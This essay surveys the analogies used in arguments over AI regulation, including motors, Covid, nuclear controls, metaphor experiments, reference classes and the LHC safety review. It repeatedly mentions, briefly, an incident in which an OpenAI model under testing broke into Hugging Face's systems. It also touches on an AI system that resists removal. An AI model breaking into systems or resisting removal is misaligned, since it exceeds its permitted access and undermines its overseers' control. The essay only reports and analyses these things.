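Regulators find it hard to ban a product when they have to prove the harm themselves. In 1989, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. Two years later, a court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. An AI regulator with the same burden would also struggle to get the evidence, since much of it would belong to AI companies.

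People can disagree about what even good evidence means. Suppose that a 100-unit dose of a chemical gives cancer to an extra 10% of rats, that people react as rats do, and that 100 million people receive a dose of 0.1 units. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the chemical will give 10,000 of them cancer, but if doses below 1 unit are harmless, it will give none of them cancer. In the 1970s, American agencies reached very different estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions of this kind.

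In 1983, a report by the National Academy of Sciences recommended that agencies separate risk assessment, which estimates the harm and how certain it is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. AI regulators should do the same. A company often chooses the tests for its own model and decides whether the results are good enough, so it can choose tests the model will pass. Independent scientists could instead estimate how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and officials who answer to the public could decide whether that was acceptable.

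The rest of pollution law is less useful against a catastrophe. Exposure limits and lawsuits work when harm accumulates slowly enough to measure and when someone survives to sue. The essay also points out that restricting what a chatbot produces may restrict free expression, which isn't a concern with industrial chemicals.

### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng thinks rules for AI models are aimed at the wrong thing. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, given to a US Senate forum in late 2023, he compared AI to the electric motor. The motor, he says, is a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender, but a motor has too many uses for anyone to say whether it is safe in general. Ng also rejects rules based on a model's size, which he compares to regulating motors by horsepower, because either a small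 motor or a large one could go into an armed drone.

Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) argued against SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, by comparing AI models to motors. Ng argued that the bill could make developers liable if someone used their model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. If motor manufacturers were liable for guided bombs, he wrote, they would stop making useful motors, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines. By contrast, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. The bill was therefore much weaker than drug approval.

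Ng supports some regulation, including rules for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars. He also wants more transparency from companies with many users, because a chatbot that talks to 100 million people can do much more harm than one that talks to 100. The largest AI developers have many users, so by his reasoning they should face some rules.

Regulators can ignore most motors because another company builds each motor into a product and can make that product safe. But people often use general-purpose AI models directly, with no other company in between. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was still being tested and was not part of any application.

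Governments also regulate some motors and engines directly. The FAA certifies aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, and countries that export nuclear equipment restrict motor parts designed for uranium centrifuges. Regulators control these parts because they can tell from the design how the parts could contribute to a disaster. Whether some AI models deserve similar treatment depends on how dangerous the models are in themselves, which we can't determine by comparing them with motors.

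Ng answers with a separate estimate of 1 in 10 million over a century, which he calls a hypothetical illustration. He multiplies a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to expose or stop it, and a 1% chance that the first system obtains the means. The estimate depends heavily on the other systems being reliable. If they had the same flaw as the first and a 50% chance of failing to stop it, the result would be 1 in 200,000.

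Many people share Ng's preference for regulating applications. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rely by default on each industry's existing laws, and doubts that anyone can define recursive self-improvement clearly enough to ban it. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with its dangers. He presents Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as unlikely allies on this point. But in the post Lind quotes, Khan says governments should pursue new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws, so she does not seem to think existing laws are enough.

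### Two lessons from Covid

Lind's headline treats the response to Covid as an overreaction. Pandemic rules are unusual because governments can impose them before they have much proof. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. National governments can then quarantine people or close borders. They cannot wait for certainty, because if cases double every three days, there will be 16 times as many after 12 days.

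An AI system that copied itself from computer to computer might spread much as an infectious disease does. But even exponential progress in AI does not by itself justify emergency powers, because a model that is twice as capable has not necessarily harmed twice as many people.

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* explains why someone might see Covid as a warning against regulating AI. It argues that institutions rewarded overconfidence during the pandemic and that governments rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly. It says the same pattern is appearing in discussions of AI oversight, where people imagine what a terrorist or a rogue state might do and conclude that governments must act in advance, often in secret.

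CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of mistaken panics. One example is a pundit who warned in 2019 of a pandemic quickly killing tens of millions, whereas Covid, it says, killed 7 million over three years. This is a poor example, because 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that countries officially reported. WHO estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far wrong.

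Other people use Covid as a warning against being unprepared. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) complains that an essay likening AI today to the early pandemic described no way for AI to do harm apart from taking people's jobs. That complaint is fair by Bartha's test. Early 2020 was dangerous because infections were multiplying, so anyone who makes the comparison should say what is multiplying in the case of AI.

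Both lessons can be right, since governments can prepare too little for an emergency and then do too much when it arrives. Poor preparation can cause the overreaction. Governments that had too few tests in early 2020 couldn't tell who was infected, so many of them ordered nearly everyone to stay at home. South Korea had improved its testing system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. It found and isolated many infected people and never imposed a full national lockdown.

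This is a reason to create narrow powers over AI in advance. With good tests, a regulator could identify the dangerous system and shut down only that one. Legislators could also make each emergency power expire unless they voted to renew it, which would answer much of the Brownstone Institute's concern.

Biosafety rules sort laboratory work with dangerous germs into four levels, each with stricter containment than the last. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI modelled partly on these, with independent examiners working inside the companies. Biosafety rules apply during research, so similar rules for AI could cover accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Drug-style approval before sale could miss such accidents.

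### Choosing a comparison by its features

Governments could also work out which features of AI matter before they choose a comparison. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering on features such as how dangerous each was, how hard it was for newcomers to develop, and whether it depended on physical things that governments could control.

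If AI proves dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, Vermeer thinks nuclear-style controls may be useful. If it poses little risk, governments could mostly leave it to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI Is Doomed*, also compares AI to the Internet, arguing for the light regulation that he credits with letting the Internet flourish in the 1990s. But Vermeer points out that the Internet posed no obvious threat to human safety when it began, whereas people have worried about the dangers of AI from the start.

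The hardest case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to build. Vermeer warns against restricting its export, as the United States once did with encryption. Determined buyers got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost business. Some products included deliberately weakened "export-grade" encryption, which was still causing security problems in 2023.

Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The pause held because the researchers were a small community who agreed about the risks and kept to technical questions. AI developers are not like this, and Vermeer notes that even many signatories of the 2023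 letter calling for a pause ignored it. He doubts that a moratorium on AI would succeed without a similar consensus, though a serious accident might create that consensus.

AI could also move from one of Vermeer's cases to another. If better algorithms make dangerous models cheap to train, nuclear-style controls might work for some years and then fail, so a government that adopted them should use those years to prepare for cheaper models.

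Governments can follow several of these examples at once, as Goodman expects, if they use them for different decisions. They could require secure containment while a company develops a model, clinical trials before it sells a chatbot to children, and an independent investigation after an accident. But for any one decision, such as whether to release a new model, legislators have to say whether the company must prove the model safe or the government must prove it dangerous. If they leave this unclear, judges will probably have to decide it when a company first challenges a regulator in court.

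## Do comparisons change what people think should be done?

A legislator who compares AI with medicines may want stricter rules than one who compares it with electric motors. The comparison may have shaped each legislator's view, or each may have picked a comparison to fit a view they already held. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in work for the Institute for Law & AI because he thinks analogies can shape how governments regulate it. They matter much less if people use them only to support opinions they already hold.

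A comparison could change how much attention people pay to a danger, how likely they think it is, or which remedy they prefer. Each of these can change without the others. Someone who hears Stuart Russell's asteroid comparison may start reading about AI without thinking a catastrophe is any more likely. Someone who does come to think it more likely may still prefer safety tests to a ban.

To test whether comparisons change people's views, researchers can give people the same facts with randomly assigned comparisons, then ask everyone the same questions. Most of the good experiments are about war and crime.

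### Hints of Munich and Vietnam

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some students read a version with hints of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in freight trains and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with hints of the Vietnam War, in which refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of that war.

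None of these details affected whether intervention would work. Yet students who read the first version recommended stronger action, as if the hints had reminded them that giving way to Hitler at Munich in 1938 made matters worse. They did not rate the crisis as more like the Second World War than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

The hints should not have affected the students' advice under Bartha's test, because the name of a hall has no causal connection with the success of a policy. So a comparison can change which remedy people prefer without giving them any reason to change their minds. But this may not apply to a senator who has argued about AI for years, because students advising on a made-up crisis have no settled opinion to defend.

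### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested whether a metaphor could have a similar effect. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real wild beast or virus in a city. People wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene.

The researchers then gave students a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. So at least 18 of every 100 students would have answered differently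 had they read the other version.

Four more experiments, with people recruited online, varied how and when readers met the metaphor.

| Experiment | Usable answers | What readers saw | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | Several beast or virus phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | 246 | One word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 220 | No metaphor, but readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
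| 4 | 178 | One word, in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 172 | One word, in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

In the last two experiments, readers chose what to investigate further instead of proposing a solution, and the percentages are the shares who chose the police or the prisons. People who start with a metaphor may therefore collect evidence that fits it.

The third experiment suggests that thinking of a beast affects readers only if they connect it with crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded from the fifth that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. If so, an essay that opens by comparing AI to an asteroid should affect readers more than one that ends with the comparison, but a single null result from 172 people is weak evidence for that.

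In the first experiment, only 3% of readers picked the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others pointed to the crime figures. Asking people why they support a ban on superintelligence may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a comparison persuaded them.

### When the effect did not appear

In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same researchers had people choose from a list of policies. The metaphor affected the choices even of people who could no longer remember it.

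Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, were not convinced by the earlier experiments. These had no neutral version of the report, so they couldn't show whether the beast metaphor pushed readers towards enforcement, the virus metaphor pushed them away from it, or both. The researchers who ran them also hadn't asked for people's views beforehand. And the version that was supposed to limit the metaphor to one word contained other phrases that suited a beast or a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems".

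Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version of the report that simply called crime a "problem", removed the supporting phrases for some readers, and in the first two experiments asked about policy before and after people read the report. They found no effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used for it.

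The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 967 people to test properly for a small effect. They recruited enough for the fourth experiment but still did not find one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They repeated their 2008–2011 studies and reported that the metaphor still had an effect even though public opinion on crime had since shifted.

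The two teams have not settled the matter. A single word can probably affect which remedy people prefer, but less reliably than one would expect from the original 18-point gap. The result may also depend on how researchers sort the answers. In the 2013 study, for example, they counted neighbourhood watch schemes and community outreach as enforcement, though outreach sounds at least as much like treating a virus.

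The finding that any report on crime changed people's minds is a useful warning for AI campaigners. An audience that favours stricter rules after a talk comparing AI to asteroids might have favoured them after any talk about the dangers of AI.

### When a president cites history

Advocates of AI rules usually say openly what they are comparing AI with and what follows from the comparison. An experiment on foreign policy is closer to this than an experiment on a single word. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), Blair, Lendway and Schwartz asked 4,444 Americans to judge how a president handled an imaginary crisis in 2030. A journal has since published the work as *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026).

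Three studies tested whether historical analogies change what people think of a president's response to a hypothetical crisis. In one crisis, China invades Taiwan and the president responds with force. Some people read only that, while others also read that the president had compared the invasion with Hitler's demands at Munich. In another, China builds a military base in Panama and the president orders a naval blockade, in some versions citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. Across the three studies, a historical analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy.

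The people who read no analogy also read no other reason for the policy, so the effect might have come from hearing any reason at all. Blair and colleagues tested this in their third study. Some participants read a version in which the president relied on experts, who warned that China would want more territory if it got Taiwan. This worked about as well as the Munich analogy, and the analogy worked better than a version in which the president drew the same lesson from a "gut" feeling. An AI campaigner might therefore persuade people just as well by explaining lead time directly, or by quoting someone who understands it, as by describing an asteroid.

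Two of the analogies had no clear effect. In each, a president considering how to respond to Iran's nuclear programme cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the government, then ordered a limited strike. The researchers suspect that these comparisons failed because they counted against a rejected option without supporting the chosen one. If so, the hard hat comparison may have the same weakness, since it suggests that modest rules are too weak but doesn't directly support any particular ban.

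The analogies had their largest effect on opinions of the president. The share of people who credited the president with qualities such as competence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 percentage points, about twice the increase in support for the policy. Comparisons may therefore persuade partly by making the speaker look well informed.

The 7.4-point effect is also more favourable to analogies than most earlier results. Blair and colleagues review experiments on other subjects, including one that compared a government's finances with a household budget, and conclude that on balance these experiments found weak effects or none. In Chile, comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

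### How officials reasoned about Vietnam

Experiments on the public cannot show whether comparisons guide policymakers, who have months to think and a great deal at stake. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's 1992 book *Analogies at War* examines this question through the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. Officials often mentioned Munich and the Korean War. A sceptic would say that they had already decided to fight and only used history to win support for the war.

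Khong used declassified records and interviews to compare what officials told the public with what they told one another. He found that they relied on the comparison with the Korean War in private as well as in public, which they would have had little reason to do if they had wanted only a slogan.

He also checked whether an analogy could explain the particular option that officials chose. Munich gave them a reason to resist aggression but little guidance on how to do it. Korea gave more specific guidance. In 1950, American forces advanced towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war against them. An official who learned from this would defend South Vietnam but avoid provoking China. In 1965, the United States chose gradual bombing and a ground war largely confined to the South, although some military leaders wanted much heavier attacks on the North. This close match between the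 lesson and the choice would be surprising if officials had cited Korea only to persuade others.

This is good evidence but not proof. Officials also try to persuade each other in private, so one who already wanted gradual escalation might have cited Korea to win over a colleague. Fear of China could have led to the same choice even if nobody had mentioned Korea. And leaders do not simply follow whichever analogy they hear. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United States could end up like France, which lost its war in Vietnam after a defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. President Lyndon Johnson rejected his advice.

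If comparisons do guide officials, it matters how officials choose them. According to Blair and colleagues, the historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers tended to use the first comparison that came to mind without checking whether it was relevant. Historians may eventually be able to repeat Khong's work for AI laws, once they can read the officials' private papers. Until then, a speech that compares AI with nuclear weapons is weak evidence of why the speaker wants a particular rule.

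### Experiments on AI

The effect of the main hazard comparisons on opinion about AI is largely unmeasured, because researchers seem to have published few, if any, experiments on it since 2023. Such an experiment could tell some people that AI is like nuclear weapons and others that it is like electricity, then ask both groups whether they want a ban. Related studies have tested stories, arguments and looser metaphors.

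Some of these studies are about attention. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which legislators responded as well to stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects as to expert information. Larger dangers do not necessarily attract more interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Comparing AI to an asteroid may therefore be a poor way to win support, even if the reasoning is sound. Satire such as Open Asteroid Impact might do better, but nobody seems to have measured whether it changed people's views.

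Attention to extinction does not seem to distract people from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reached this conclusion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Max Tegmark had used his asteroid comparison to answer the worry about distraction, but the research is a better answer because it concerns what people do when they hear about AI.

Arguments have had little effect on how likely people think a catastrophe is. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal poll that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 65% kept their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

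One argument compared advanced AI to a second intelligent species that might come to dominate people. This analogy raised estimates less than arguments about people misusing AI or failing to keep up with it. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so their ratings are a poor measure of whether an argument is any good.

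An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the results suggested this was because the argument put the experts' estimate at around 5%, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Tegmark's asteroid essay could have the same problem, because someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 24% may be reassured that half of AI researchers put it at 10% or more.

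Metaphors have changed some beliefs about more ordinary harms. The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies communication, surveyed 7,867 adults in three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. According to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read that AI echoes the interests of the powerful than in a control group. When the metaphor mentioned only society's biases, the difference was 1.75% and not statistically significant. The control group read nothing, so the explanation around the metaphor may account for much of the difference. The researchers also asked about policies, including a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, but their published graphs show only beliefs about AI.

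FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends telling people that AI is not conscious in the way humans are. In interviews, this seemed to reassure some people who had feared that AI would take over. It should not have reassured them much, since a chess program can beat people without being conscious. As with Gilovich's students, their change of opinion does not show that they had a good reason for it.

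People can also want regulation without thinking AI is an especially likely cause of extinction. In Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, only 4% of people named AI as the most likely cause, while 42% named nuclear war and 8% a pandemic. Most still supported regulating AI. Campaigners who use comparisons to make the danger seem more likely may therefore be promoting a belief that many supporters of regulation do not hold.

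The closest test of whether comparisons change which policies people prefer is a 2021 research note, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In a nationally representative survey, some people read about AI as social progress and others as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures, including some of menacing robots from films, made no difference. The difference between the groups suggests that a broad description can affect support for a ban, but a Pandora's box is a much vaguer comparison than a nuclear weapon and doesn't suggest any particular rule.

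A real incident may be more persuasive than any comparison. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious held focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants supported six policies, including government safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The first-round script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second-round script replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them, and they brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves.

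Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it cannot say how much of the difference came from the break-in. It was also trying to find a message that worked. Still, the result fits the doubts about analogy in earlier sections. Comparing AI to an asteroid only conveys what a disaster would be like, whereas the break-in was something an AI system had done.

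Researchers could test the effects of the main comparisons fairly easily. They would randomly assign people to read the nuclear comparison, the electricity comparison, the same arguments without a comparison, or nothing, then ask how likely a catastrophe is and which laws they want. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted. With about 800 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points, roughly the size of the effect that a historical analogy had on support for the president's strategy.

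## What can an analogy establish about a technology with no precedent?

A comparison can change someone's mind without giving them any evidence. Evidence about superintelligence is especially hard to find because nobody has built one. To estimate how likely an outcome is, people often start with a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old driver, for example, counts accidents among other 40-year-old drivers. People disagree about which past cases to count for AI.

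### Choosing the past cases

Some people compare AI to earlier technologies, none of which ended humanity. Others compare it to the arrival of a more capable species or society, which has often gone badly for those already there. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* gives the example of Europeans invading the Americas with vastly superior technology. Others think AI resembles nothing in the past.

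The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating an event's probability from a short record by adding one to the number of times it happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first total by the second. The rule never gives zero, which makes it useful for events that have not happened yet. The table applies it to several classes, using invented counts except for the rough age of our species.

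| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Chance of disaster in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major technologies | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Technologies that some scientists feared could end humanity | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 0 | 1 in 300,000 (about 1 in 3,000 per century) |
| Meetings between a weaker group and a far more capable one | 10 | 7 | 67% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |

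The estimates differ enormously, although every row uses the same facts about AI. The last row is the least informative because its 50% reflects a lack of observations rather than the level of danger. Laplace's rule gives the same figure for anything that nobody has had a chance to observe, including the possibility that superintelligence will make everyone immortal.

Under Bartha's test, people should choose the reference class by the features that produce the outcome. Humanity survived earlier technologies partly because they had no aims of their own and people could usually stop using them. A superintelligence might differ in both respects. Bengio's comparison also depends on a particular feature, that bargains between two sides last only when neither can be confident of defeating the other. This would be a good reason to expect people to lose to a superintelligence whose aims conflicted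 with ours.

But the comparison does not show that a superintelligence would have such aims. Europeans arrived already wanting land and gold, whereas developers have some influence over what an AI system pursues. Disease also caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and nothing in Bengio's argument corresponds to it. Bengio also argues more generally, without relying on this example, that people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

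### A base rate of zero

Some critics of AI forecasts argue that because humans have never gone extinct, the base rate of human extinction is zero, and that any estimate of the risk from AI should therefore start from zero.

A low initial estimate of risk is sensible when the causes at work are the same as before, but the past record is much less informative about a new cause. As of 5 August 1945, the day before the bombing of Hiroshima, atomic bombs had destroyed no cities. The base rate also depends on the reference class. If the class is all species that have ever lived, for example, the base rate of extinction is high, because more than 99% of them are extinct, including every other species of human.

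Another reply is that no observer could have recorded any other value. Suppose 1,000 civilisations on separate planets each invent ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has an even chance of wiping out its inventors. About one civilisation will survive all ten. Its historians will record ten technologies and no extinctions, as they would if the technologies had been harmless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this point about particle colliders in 2005, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recount in *Probing the Improbable*.

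Philosophers disagree about how strong this reply is. In the example, a civilisation is about a thousand times more likely to survive if the technologies are harmless, so some philosophers think that being alive is itself evidence of safety. The reply also applies only to disasters that leave no one to record them. Survivors could have recorded a technology that suddenly killed half of humanity, but no such record exists. That is some evidence that technologies rarely do harm on such a scale, but it comes entirely from technologies that people operated.

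### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about reference classes. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to redesign itself might improve explosively, and that no past event was similar enough to help predict this.

Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that people understand new things through abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A hammer may therefore resemble a mask as a decoration, but that resemblance doesn't help us judge how hard either one is to carry around. On this view, no resemblance is deep or shallow in itself, and we should judge an abstraction by whether it suits the question.

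Hanson preferred to analyze self-improving AI with concepts from the economics of innovation and growth. He trusted them because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on other systems. He grouped AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asking where the grouping came from. Someone might predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because they know how the poison acts on nerves and muscles, even if they have never seen a case. Only knowledge of how the poison acts would help if nobody had drunk hemlock before. He wrote that to put AI in the same class as farming and industry was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

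Yudkowsky's example of an event without precedent was the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing earlier resembled the spread of life, so no one could have predicted it from a list of past events. But the atoms behaved as atoms always had, so someone who understood them could in principle have worked out what would follow. Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have managed this without hindsight, and a method that works only in principle is not much help to a legislator.

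Hanson would accept a prediction if it used concepts that had survived testing elsewhere, and Yudkowsky would accept one if it followed from the behaviour of well-understood parts. Each had trouble meeting the other's standard. Hanson's class had only three members, all driven by human brains that stayed much the same. Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement included a mechanism that few people had tested.

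He illustrated the mechanism with a wheelbarrow. The distance it travels grows steadily if a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, but exponentially if its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. Whether AI research behaves this way depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one, and growth economists have methods for studying that. Resolving the current disagreement between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo over how far AI can speed up research without more computing power requires both a mechanism and measurements.

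Anyone can claim that their case is unique. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character worries that software managers will use this excuse to ignore how late other projects ran. Another replies that differences come in degrees. If you have watched many people sleep for eight hours, you can expect the next person to do the same, but you should be less confident about a cat. By this standard, a person who says AI has no precedent should name the difference and explain why it would change the outcome.

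### Does the gorilla escape the analogy trap?

Some scholars think analogies have already misled AI policy. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, describe an "analogy trap" in which governments treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because they have laws for those things, and end up with conflicting rules. They see the same pattern with Bitcoin, which US authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when they regulate trading.

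Hanson's hammer example suggests that giving one thing several labels can be harmless, since a tax collector and a market regulator have different purposes. A label causes problems when officials use it for a purpose it does not suit, such as relying on rules about selling products to prevent accidents during development.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want governments to treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The gorilla in the title is the proverbial 800-pound one, and it conveys only that AI is too big to ignore. Their argument relies instead on an analogy with corporations. Because other people had to negotiate with corporations and respond to what they did, courts came to treat them as actors without supposing that they had minds. The paper argues that some AI systems are now in a similar position, because other actors have to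 plan around them, treat their outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass them. It proposes checks and balances like those in a constitution.

The gorilla comparison is also an analogy, so it is open to the same objection. The paper concedes that institutions normally learn by analogy, so it must show that its own comparison is better than the ones it rejects. The comparison is weak at a point the remedy depends on. Companies and governments respond to checks partly because they have something to lose, such as money or office. But the paper itself observes that an AI system cannot explain a failure, promise reform or rebuild trust unless people do it on the system's behalf.

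One of its examples also seems not to fit its own definition. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled, then abandoned the algorithm after a public outcry, so officials could bypass it. A future AI system that controlled money and resisted removal would fit the definition better. But checks and balances also assume that no actor can overpower all the others, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that assumption.

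### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists have had to judge more than once whether an unprecedented experiment could destroy the world. In the 1940s, scientists developing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos considered whether the heat of an explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that consumed the atmosphere. They had no past cases to count, but they knew a good deal about nuclei, heat and radiation.

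Such a fire spreads only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. The physicists therefore calculated, for a range of temperatures, how much energy the nitrogen would release and how much the hot air would radiate away. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react almost whenever they met. The losses still exceeded the gains, though by a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1 at the most worrying temperatures, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report on these calculations, which concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely "whatever the temperature".

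This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for, since the physicists predicted a new event from parts they had studied. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their analysis convincing but notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. He adds that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

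In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average. Compton's figure became famous, but Kent could find nothing in the 1946 analysis from which anyone could have derived it. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The calculation supported a conclusion about whether the air could burn, but the probability people later attached to it only made it look more precise.

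### An analogy with cosmic rays

A later case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine at CERN that smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

Physicists answered with an analogy to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. Some of these collisions release more energy than any in the LHC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than 30 billion trillion cosmic rays energetic enough to cause such collisions had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two largest detectors would record about 100 million billion collisions over its lifetime. The Earth had therefore already undergone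 the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, about a billion.

The analogy is strong because the same physics governs both kinds of collision. A collision's possible products depend on the particles and their energy, and a proton from space is the same as a proton in a collider. The physicists were also reasoning from more extreme natural collisions to milder artificial ones.

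Cosmic-ray collisions differ from those in the LHC in one important way. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues argued that most black holes from either source would carry an electric charge, and that the Earth or the Sun would stop these whatever their initial speed. An uncharged one might escape the Earth, but a white dwarf or neutron star is dense enough to stop it. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

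The physicists repaired their analogy by looking for another case in which the difference disappeared. People who compare AI with other hazards seldom do this. They usually defend the similarities or concede the difference.

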